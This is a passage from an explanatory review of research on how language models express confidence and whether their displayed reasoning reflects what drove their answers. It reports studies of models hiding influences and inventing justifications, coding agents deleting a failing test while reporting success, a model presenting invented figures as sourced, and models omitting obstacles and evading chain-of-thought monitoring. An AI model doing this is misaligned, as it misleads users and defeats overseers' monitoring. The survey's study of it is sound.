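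The researchers also compared how often participants abandoned a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. This index was 0.14 on the calibrated puzzles and 0.46 on the miscalibrated ones. A similar index for rejecting right advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29, where a value above 1 means that participants rejected the advice more often than they accepted it. Low confidence in right advice was therefore especially damaging, because participants who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it.

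These results exaggerate what better calibration could achieve in practice. The labels on the "calibrated" puzzles perfectly separated right advice from wrong, while those on the "miscalibrated" puzzles were always misleading. Real models fall in between. The two groups also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

### Confidence in the whole answer, its steps or its words

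A language model's answer usually makes several claims, and one number can't show which of them is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. They gave eight difficult medical questions each to 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

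The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48:

- One group saw no uncertainty information.
- Another saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer.
- A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The last saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

The percentages for whole answers and reasoning steps came from the model's stated confidence, and the shading came from its token probabilities. The table shows the main results.

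| Uncertainty shown for | Final answers right | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 67% | 56% | 34% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 62% | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 65% | 67% | 32% | 25% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 65% | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.16 |

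None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by a similar amount whether its answer was right or wrong. Perhaps readers took the unshaded words as confirmed, but a high token probability may mean only that the wording was predictable.

Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step reduced outside checking, even though the participants who saw it were the least confident in their own answers. They also reported relying on the AI more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed to give people enough information to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Less checking would be a problem if the model's percentages were wrong, because a web search could reveal an error that the percentages didn't show.

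Participants who saw the diagram searched less, but much of the searching they skipped was on questions where the AI was right. They searched on 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. The group with no uncertainty information searched on 34% of questions overall. Participants who saw the diagram may have been better at choosing what to check, but this did not make their answers more accurate.

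The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the numbers. The model's uncertainty estimates may also have been too poor to help. The researchers deliberately kept answers for which the model was confidently wrong, since real systems produce them. Checking the answers was also hard. One participant reported verifying them carefully and being very confident, but got only half right.

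A plain expression of doubt may encourage people to check sources. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, adding "I'm not sure" raised how often people opened a source from 30% to 70%, but the study had only six participants.

### Numbers and phrases

A model can also say that late delivery is "unlikely" instead of giving a percentage, but people often read such phrases differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies into average readings of 85% for "very likely", 72% for "quite likely", 66% for "likely", 59% for "somewhat likely" and 21% for "not likely". These averages hide the differences between readers, which can lead to different decisions. The average for "not likely" is just above the manager's 20% threshold, so one manager might read it as 15% and buy no reserve stock, while another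 might read it as 30% and buy some.

Models may also use a probability phrase differently from their readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 models gave for 11 such phrases with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, but usually gave higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading, because some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%.

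For "unlikely", most models also gave higher probabilities than people did. If a model calls a side effect unlikely, a patient may think the risk is lower than the model's estimate. The researchers found only weak evidence that the gap is larger for negative phrases such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely". They tested the phrases without context, and a model may assign "unlikely" a different probability for rain than for a fatal reaction.

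Petridis and colleagues then tested how much information a model loses when it turns a number into a phrase. They gave each model a percentage, asked for a phrase to express it, and asked separately what percentage that phrase meant. The two percentages differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28 points for the small model Llama 3 8B. Always answering "50%" would give an average error of 25 points.

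A developer can reduce this problem by choosing phrases according to how people interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this using average interpretations of 35 phrases. But a fixed list can't remove the differences between readers.

Fregosi and colleagues used labels instead of numbers because people disagree about whether a given percentage is high. Earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence in one case and medium confidence in another. This matters less to someone with a threshold, who can compare 75% with it directly. None of these experiments compared the decisions of people given a number with those of people given the equivalent phrase. A number is still the better choice for a decision that depends on costs, because the calculation needs one, though a phrase can go beside it.

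### When a probability improves a decision

A probability is most useful when it shows people which cases need more attention and they have a good way to handle them. Suppose a model recommends suppliers for 100 orders. It gives 70 of its recommendations a 90% chance of being right and the other 30 a 50% chance, and both figures are accurate. If the manager accepts them all, she gets 63 + 15 = 78 orders right.

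If her own judgment on the 30 doubtful orders is also right half the time, using it gains nothing. Participants in the census experiment were in a similar position. But if she phones both suppliers about those 30 orders and then chooses correctly 80% of the time, she gets 63 + 24 = 87 right.

If the model gave every order the same probability, she wouldn't know which suppliers to call. If it gave its best recommendations low probabilities, she would waste her calls on them and might replace right choices with wrong ones.

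*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are most overconfident on hard tasks. People are also least able to spot mistakes on those tasks. The experiments described here used scripted advisers or older models, so they don't show how people would respond to probabilities from the newest models.

They also leave out what may be the main benefit of a probability, that people can compare it with their own threshold for acting. Participants had to decide whether an answer was right, and the researchers counted every mistake equally. The manager can use an accurate chance of late delivery this way without having more information about timber than the model has.

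This use requires an accurate number, even if an exaggerated one would make people follow good advice more often. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. But an exaggerated probability could fall on the wrong side of the manager's threshold.

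## Does the displayed reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

The manager can check supplier B's delivery records, but she can't check whether those records or a remark about her managing director's preference led the model to recommend B. Researchers can plant an influence like this and measure how often the reasoning leaves it out. Models often leave it out, but the rate varies widely with the model, the kind of influence and how omissions are counted.

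### How a hint test works

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue. The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer, say B.
2. Ask it again with a cue that favours another option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the case if the model now answers C, and discard it otherwise.
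4. Check whether the new chain of thought mentions the cue.

Suppose researchers do this with 1,000 questions that have four options each. With the cue, the model keeps its original answer on 700 questions, switches to the cued option on 240, and switches to one of the other two options on 60. If 60 of those 240 chains of thought mention the cue, the rate is 25%.

That figure is slightly too low. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 240 would have moved to the cued option anyway, and their chains of thought had no influence to report. The moves to the uncued options show roughly how many. There were 60 of these across two options, or 30 per option, so about 30 of the moves to the cued option were probably due to chance too. Removing them leaves 60/210, or 29%. With n options,

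corrected rate = chains that mention the cue / (moves to the cued option − moves to other options / (n − 2))

The correction assumes that a chance move is equally likely to land on any of the options, and that the model doesn't mention the cue in those cases. The correction matters most when the cue is weak. If only 60 answers had moved to the cued option, about half of those moves would have been due to chance.

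The test covers only influences that researchers thought to plant, and only cases in which the influence changed the answer. It would not count a cue that made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

### From patterned examples to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test before reasoning models existed. They gave models a few worked examples before each question and reordered the options in those examples so that the right answers followed a pattern, such as always coming first. The pattern swayed the models' answers to new questions, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the same was true of answers suggested by a supposed expert. That result is more troubling because a model could easily repeat an expert's suggestion, whereas a pattern in the positions of earlier answers is hard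 to put into words.

Reasoning models write much more than other models before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, tested two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the models hints, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. The hints included a professor's opinion, made-up "metadata" containing the answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving the answer found there.

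Across all kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases in which it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. But for the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned them 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 19%. Someone who chose DeepSeek-R1 for its higher average would have chosen the model that less often revealed that an answer came from an improper source.

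The chains of thought that omitted the hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't a result of keeping the reasoning short. In one of Anthropic's examples, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish, a wrong answer. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. A reader who takes length as a sign of care would be most reassured by this kind of reasoning. (Mentions also seemed to be rarer on harder questions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, which could explain part of the difference in length.)

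These results come from somewhat contrived multiple-choice quizzes. Anthropic points out that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. On a harder task, a model might have to write down the information it is using, which would make the influence visible.

### Does further training help?

The researchers tested a version of that idea by training an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it for correct results. They hoped this would make the model use its chain of thought more, and then mention hints more often.

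Training at first raised the rate by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and by 41% on another. The rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad exam covering many academic subjects, and at 20% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, despite much more training.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to, and it learned to do so in more than 99% of cases. In most versions of the experiment, fewer than 2% of its chains of thought mentioned the hint. Instead, the model often made up an argument for the wrong answer.

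The reward depended only on the answer, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to mention the hint. The same could happen with an advice tool whose developer rewards it when users accept its recommendations. If users tend to accept whatever their director already favours, the tool could learn to recommend that option and cite delivery records as the reason. The experiment shows that a model can learn a shortcut thoroughly without learning to report it, but not that any commercial product does this.

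### Hints that help and hints that mislead

Whether a hint helps or misleads can also affect how often a model mentions it. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but mentioned fewer than 2% of helpful hints.

The model rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint. The hint apparently changed how the model worked, even though the chain of thought rarely mentioned it. This counts against the innocent explanation that the model solved the puzzle by itself and had no use for a hint that agreed with its solution.

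The 94.6% is far above the 39% that Anthropic found for the same model, but the tasks and hints were different. A misleading hint in a logic puzzle is likely to conflict with the model's own working, which gives the model a reason to mention it. A hint about an exam question that the model is unsure of may cause no such conflict.

An unmentioned hint can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose the managing director is right that B is the better supplier, and the model recommends B partly because of his remark. The manager may think she has two independent opinions in favour of B, when the second is partly based on the first. If the model also checked its work less because of the remark, its agreement is even weaker evidence for B.

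### Newer open models

Young ran the hint test on 12 open reasoning models, using the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of the runs with a hint.

The models acknowledged the hint much more often than the earlier results suggest. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

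Models were least likely to mention consistency hints (35.5%), which present an option as the model's own earlier answer, and sycophancy hints (53.9%), which present it as somebody else's opinion. Young had expected them to be least open about metadata and about hints that exposed the code for grading the answers. Consistency and sycophancy hints are also the most likely to turn up in an ordinary conversation. The manager may well mention what her director thinks or ask the model to reconsider a choice it has already made.

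The exact percentages depend on the classification method. Young used a program that looks for certain phrases, followed by a panel of three language models, and checked the results with a fourth model. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Such differences probably can't explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models, but a small gap between two models means little. Comparisons with the 25% and 39% from the earlier study need the same caution because that study used a different procedure.

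Young also used keywords to compare how often the chain of thought and the answer text that follows it acknowledged the hint. About 87.5% of the chains of thought did, but only about 28.6% of the answer texts. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their answers.

Calling this suppression goes further than the figures support. A keyword count can't distinguish "the professor says C, so I'll go with C" from "the professor says C, but I should check". The answer text is also usually much shorter than the reasoning before it and leaves out most of what the reasoning contained. Showing that models suppress hints in particular would require evidence that they drop hints more often than other considerations that mattered as much. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the answer text will learn about far fewer of these influences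 than one who can read the chain of thought.

None of these studies covers GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw chains of thought, so an outside researcher could test only whether the summary or the reply mentioned the hint. If neither did, the researcher could not tell whether the chain of thought had also omitted it.

### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Real questions seldom contain a planted hint, so the results of hint tests may be specific to artificial prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, by checking for contradictions between a model's answers to related questions.

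For example, the manager could ask "Is supplier A more reliable than supplier B?" and, in a new conversation, "Is supplier B more reliable than supplier A?" A model that answers yes both times has contradicted itself. It might justify the first answer with A's long history and the second with B's record over the past year. Both arguments could be accurate and sound sensible. But if the model judged reliability by the past year's record, it should have used that standard both times. It seems to have reached its answers some other way, perhaps through a tendency to say yes, and then picked a standard to justify each one.

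One contradictory pair of answers is weak evidence, because an uncertain model's answers may vary by chance. The evidence is stronger if, across repeated runs, the model keeps answering yes to both questions and switching standards between them.

Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in these more natural conditions, so the problem isn't limited to prompts with planted hints. As their paper's title implies, this doesn't show that such reasoning is the norm. Young adds that Arcuschin and colleagues distinguish failing a hint test from the broader question of whether reasoning is faithful in ordinary use. Contradictions are also harder to interpret than hint tests, because they show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete but not which influence it left out.

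### Can a hint work through the reasoning without appearing in it?

A chain of thought can omit a hint without being a false account of how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model performs far more internal operations than a few paragraphs of text can describe, so the text may leave out the hint and still describe other steps that led to the answer.

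They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought didn't mention the hint. When the hint was in metadata or was a black square marking an option, almost none mentioned it. Yet many of the same chains of thought, more than half in some models, counted as faithful under other tests, which alter or delete reasoning steps.

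Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the hint influenced the answer partly through the chain of thought. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. A hint can affect the answer directly, because it is still in the model's input when the model answers, or indirectly, by changing the chain of thought. The researchers separated these two routes by combining questions and chains of thought from different runs. The table shows made-up probabilities of the hinted answer for each combination.

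| | Chain of thought written without the hint | Chain of thought written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 5% | 45% |
| Question with the hint | 25% | 70% |

Adding the hint to the question while keeping the original chain of thought raises the probability from 5% to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. Keeping the original question but substituting the chain of thought written under the hint's influence raises it from 5% to 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points. In symbols, with x for the question, c for the chain of thought and the subscript h for "with the hint",

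direct effect = average of P(hinted answer | xₕ, c) − P(hinted answer | x, c)

indirect effect = average of P(hinted answer | x, cₕ) − P(hinted answer | x, c)

(The two effects needn't add up to the total, which is 65 points here, because the hint and the altered reasoning can reinforce each other.)

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. None of these chains of thought mentioned the hint, but if they had only justified an answer that the hint had already settled, the indirect effect would have been zero.

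Which effect was larger depended on the model and the type of hint. For Gemma, the direct effect was significantly larger on two of the three sets of questions. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger on two. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, which states the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. The reasoning worked partly by making the hinted option more probable and partly by making the other options less probable.

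Results varied more among larger models. Llama-3.3-70B showed indirect effects with all three kinds of hint. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, showed an indirect effect with the professor's hint on one of two sets of questions. With metadata, its indirect effect was negative on both sets, meaning that the chain of thought written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely. In those cases, the model must have moved to the hinted answer despite its written reasoning, which is much closer to what people usually mean by unfaithful.

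Zaman and Srivastava also looked for traces of the hint inside the models when the chain of thought never mentioned the professor. They translated activations from intermediate layers into the words those activations most favoured. Words such as "professor" still appeared, particularly when the model was about to state an answer, wrote "however", or began a new numbered step. The hint may therefore have shaped the argument from an early stage, although, as with a probe, finding the information in the activations doesn't show that the model used it.

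### More attempts, more mentions

Their other argument is that a model may mention the hint if it has more chances to. They had each model produce 128 responses per question and kept those that gave the hinted answer. If n responses remain and c of them mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint, this probability reached nearly 90% for Gemma at 16 responses. It stayed below 50% for the two Llama models, and extra responses made little difference with metadata or black squares.

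Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that many omissions are due to incompleteness, and suggest that tight length limits are often the cause, but their figures don't establish this. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be under 2%. So a steep rise for one hint and a flat line for another could reflect different chances of a mention in any single response, whatever causes the omissions. Drawing more responses also doesn't give any single response more room. Anthropic's finding that chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did also counts against a lack of space as the main explanation, at least for the models it tested.

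The counting of mentions was also error-prone. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint matched the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but mainly because most chains of thought didn't mention it. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. One reported mention among 16 responses is enough to count as a success, so false reports could inflate the 90%. Missed mentions could also have caused some chains of thought to be wrongly classed as not mentioning the hint. To check whether this affected their conclusions, the researchers repeated the tests that alter reasoning or unlearn its steps, using only chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

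A person asking for advice reads one response, so the relevant figure for her is the chance that it mentions the influence. The higher figure would apply only if she asked 16 times and read all the reasoning.

### What the hint test still shows

The mediation results are the stronger part of the reply. They show that a chain of thought can contribute to the answer even when it leaves out a hint. But it can still mislead the reader about where the answer came from.

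Suppose the remark about the managing director makes the model look for B's strengths and A's weaknesses. It writes that B delivered 11 of its last 12 orders on time, omits that A has a newer warehouse, and concludes from this that B is better. The delivery record did contribute to the recommendation. In a mediation test, swapping in this reasoning would make the model more likely to recommend B even if the question didn't mention the director. But the manager still wouldn't know that the model selected the facts to suit him.

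Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is useful for measuring whether a model reports an influence that researchers know changed its answer, but they object to treating it as a measure of faithfulness in general. A model can pass without being faithful by mentioning a hint that had little to do with its decision. If developers trained models to pass, the models might learn to mention hints from professors and metadata without becoming more open about anything else.

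So a low score means that a reader can't count on the reasoning to disclose an outside influence, even if every step in it contributed to the answer. A high score is reassuring mainly about the kinds of influence tested. If the reasoning doesn't mention the director's preference, that is therefore poor evidence that the preference had no effect. The manager would do better to leave the preference out when she asks for a recommendation.

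### Obstacles missing from reports to users

Sometimes the chain of thought contains relevant information that the reply to the user leaves out. This is easiest to see with agents, models that carry out tasks such as editing software and then report on their work.

Transluce, an AI research organisation, studied 8,600 real programming sessions (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of software tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test and that most of the core functionality remained intact. In its report to the user, it listed the tests as converted, with a tick beside them, although it had deleted one. Transluce found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170.

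Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which a model was answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. It couldn't find the figures, so it based its answer entirely on invented ones and presented them as coming from a legitimate source.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of such problems. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it told users about its work.

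The problem persisted in the models that OpenAI released next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report from November, covers it in a section called "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that stops a task from going as planned. According to the card's overview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This only compares them with an earlier model, so it doesn't mean that such omissions are common.

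A problem the agent ran into but didn't mention can matter more to the manager than a hint it didn't mention. Suppose she asks an agent to compare the two suppliers' delivery records, and it can't open the file for A. If it estimates A's record from a few old emails and writes "7 of 12 orders on time", she can't tell from that sentence that it never read the file. The failure to open the file might well appear in the chain of thought, as the removed test did in Transluce's example, but she would normally not see that text.

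Even someone who could read it might not find everything that influenced the answer. According to the same overview, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The safest course is for the manager to open A's delivery file herself.

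## Does the answer depend on the displayed reasoning?

Hint tests show whether the reasoning mentions an outside influence, but the reasoning itself may not have affected the answer. Even if the sentence about delivery records is completely accurate, the model might have recommended B without writing it.

A question can affect the answer by the same two routes as a hint:

- question → written reasoning → answer
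- question → answer

If the model goes directly from the question to the answer, the sentence about B's delivery record doesn't affect the recommendation, although a model can also use the direct route and the displayed reasoning together. This matters to the manager when she finds a mistake in the reasoning. She should distrust the recommendation if it depended on the mistake, but if it didn't, she learns little about whether B is the better choice by correcting it.

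### Changing the reasoning

Researchers tell the routes apart by keeping the question fixed, altering the reasoning and having the model answer from the altered text. Suppose the model wrote: "A delivered 7 of its last 12 orders on time. B delivered 11 of 12. A late delivery would stop the line. Reliability is worth the extra 4%."

| Intervention | Example | What it means if the answer stays the same |
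|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | Keep only the first sentence | The model may not need the rest |
| Inserting an error | Change B's record to 3 of 12 | The model may be ignoring the figure, or it may have noticed the error |
| Paraphrasing | Reword every sentence | The answer doesn't depend on the exact wording |
| Deleting a step | Remove the sentence about B's record | The model may not need that sentence |

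If paraphrasing the reasoning changed the answer, that would be worrying, because it would suggest that the model was using something in the wording that a human reader wouldn't see.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran early experiments of this kind, before reasoning models existed. Later papers cite them for finding that a model's answer is sometimes settled before its reasoning is finished, and can be unaffected by details of the reasoning it has written.

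The model didn't write the altered text, so a changed answer may reflect confusion rather than reliance on the displayed reasoning. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model still has the question and may silently redo the step the researchers removed.

### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the deletion test to 16 models. The test needs no access to a model's internals, so they could include closed models. They removed each sentence of the reasoning in turn and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it still reached the same answer, which they call sufficiency.

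When Claude Opus 4.6 answered 486 medical questions, removing any one step of its reasoning changed the answer less than 2% of the time. In the paper's opening example, a 61-year-old man falls ill two weeks after a heart procedure. The reasoning lists a mottled rash, kidney injury and a raised count of one type of white blood cell, and reaches a diagnosis after 11 steps. A doctor would take the blood count as evidence for that diagnosis, but according to these results, Claude would almost always give the same answer without it.

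Claude's necessity was at most 15% on each of the six kinds of task, although it answered 86–96% of the questions correctly. Asking for better reasons doesn't seem to help. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps per film review instead of 12, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Individual reasoning steps mattered more when the evidence conflicted. Deleting a step changed 3% of Claude's answers on made-up reviews that gave only one clue to the reviewer's opinion, and 35% on mixed reviews such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Choosing between a cheaper supplier and a more reliable one is more like the mixed reviews, so the figure from the medical questions may understate how much reasoning matters in such a decision.

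### Why a removable step can still matter

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like Claude's "decorative", but low necessity doesn't establish that. Suppose a model recommends B whenever at least two reasons favour it, and it has written down three. Deleting any one reason leaves two, so the answer never changes and necessity is 0%. Yet the model needs the reasoning, because deleting two reasons would change the answer. One reason alone isn't enough, so sufficiency is 0% as well. The paper combines the two measures into a single score:

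score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The score here is 0 × 1 = 0, the same as for reasoning that the model ignores completely.

In reply to this objection, Basu and Chakraborty argue that if a model has k independent lines of reasoning, each enough to reach the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1%. They conclude that redundancy could explain this only if the model had at least 1,000 lines of reasoning about each review, which is absurd.

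But the inequality gives the opposite bound. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000. Two lines of reasoning are enough to make necessity zero, because the model can use one when the other is missing a step.

A better test of whether the model needs its reasoning is to remove all of it. Basu and Chakraborty did this for some combinations of model and task by asking for the answer alone:

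| Model and task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by deleting one step |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Ultra, mathematics | 43 points | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, mathematics | 55 points | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, film reviews | −1 point | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, film reviews | −5 points | 15% |

DeepSeek's mathematics results show that the deletion test can be misleading. The model did far worse without reasoning, but it rarely needed any particular step. On film reviews, reasoning didn't make DeepSeek or Claude more accurate, which is better evidence that the reasoning was decorative than the deletion results are. Comparing Claude's accuracy with and without reasoning on the 486 medical questions would show whether it needed its reasoning there.

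Some of the study's other figures may come from replies that contained no usable answer. Without reasoning, the model Kimi-K2.5 was right on at most 3% of film reviews. The researchers tried three prompt formats, got equally low results and concluded that Kimi can't answer without reasoning. But a model that couldn't reason would guess, and because each review had only two possible answers, it would get about half right.

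The same doubt applies to OpenAI's o4-mini, the study's best example of reasoning that matters. On film reviews, deleting a step changed 88% of its answers, and one step alone led to the original answer only 1.6% of the time. Even an uninformative step should lead to the original answer about half the time. If the researchers counted missing answers as changed ones, o4-mini's reasoning would look much more necessary than it is.

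This weakens the paper's claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes individual steps matter. The claim rests mainly on o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Basu and Chakraborty also count Grok-4's reasoning mode as a model without such training, but its developer hasn't disclosed its training. They classified it by its behaviour, so it can't be independent evidence for their claim. They also cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

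### Measuring the flow of information

In May 2026, Jia, Benton and Easley, in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, proposed measures that don't require a new test for every task. They argue that faithful reasoning should have three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning as a whole contains enough information to predict the answer. (Basu and Chakraborty use the same word for a single step.)
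- **Completeness:** once you know the reasoning, the question tells you nothing more about the answer.
- **Necessity:** the answer changes if the reasoning changes.

Here P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer. Sufficiency means that H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer given the reasoning, is low. Completeness means that I(P; A | C), the information the prompt adds about the answer once the reasoning is known, is close to zero.

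A recommendation can have one property without the others. A one-sided case for B that omits the managing director's stated preference is sufficient, because anyone who reads it can predict the recommendation. The case isn't complete if that preference also pushes the model towards B directly.

One way to measure the two routes is to block the model's access to part of the text while it answers, then compare the probabilities. Suppose it gives B 90% when it can use everything, 60% without the question and 50% without the reasoning, with the rest going to A. The researchers measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical:

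D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability of each answer with the full text and q is its probability with part of the text blocked.

- Without the question: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23
- Without the reasoning: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

In this example, the answer depends more on the reasoning than on direct access to the question.

Another way is to calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the model's representation of each token. The researchers add up the sensitivities for the question and for the reasoning, then compute each one's share of the total. (A long chain of thought has more tokens to add up, which could increase its share regardless of how the model uses it.)

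Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the sufficiency and sensitivity measures. On the measure that blocked the reasoning, DeepSeek scored as more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant.

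The researchers conclude that blocking the reasoning is not a reliable measure of faithfulness by itself. The standard they judged it against may instead have been unsuitable, because a model can acknowledge a hint in reasoning that it hardly uses, or depend heavily on reasoning that omits the hint, as Zaman and Srivastava found. With only two models to rank, even a useless measure would get the order right half the time. The results therefore justify testing the measures on more models, but not yet using them to certify an advice tool.

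### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit. Combining the two results gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was instead the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

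The explanation was plausible and led to the right total, but the model had used a different method. It did the sum without writing any steps and explained it afterwards, so the example doesn't show what happens when the model writes steps first and then uses them.

According to Basu and Chakraborty, Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to show that models' activations encode a decision before the models write any reasoning. This resembles the finding that a model can compute its confidence before anyone asks for it. The reasoning may still change the decision, just as a manager who favours B before opening the delivery records might change her mind after reading them. To judge the role of reasoning, one would need to know how often it overturns the early preference.

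Basu and Chakraborty also tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 15 mathematics problems. When the model was about to state its answer, its top-ranked token had stopped changing by layer 7 of 28. They take this as a sign that the model had determined the answer before the reasoning could contribute. That doesn't follow, because the finished reasoning was already in the text and even the earliest layers could use it.

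In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues, in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, proposed a way to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's activations. Their method, called VERITAS, works as follows:

1. For questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain of thought, it finds how the model's activations differ between the two.
2. It translates those differences into words, using an estimate of how activations in each layer affect what the model later writes.
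3. For a new chain of thought, it measures how strongly the activations match these words in each layer and at each stage of the reasoning.
4. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the reasoning faithful or unfaithful.

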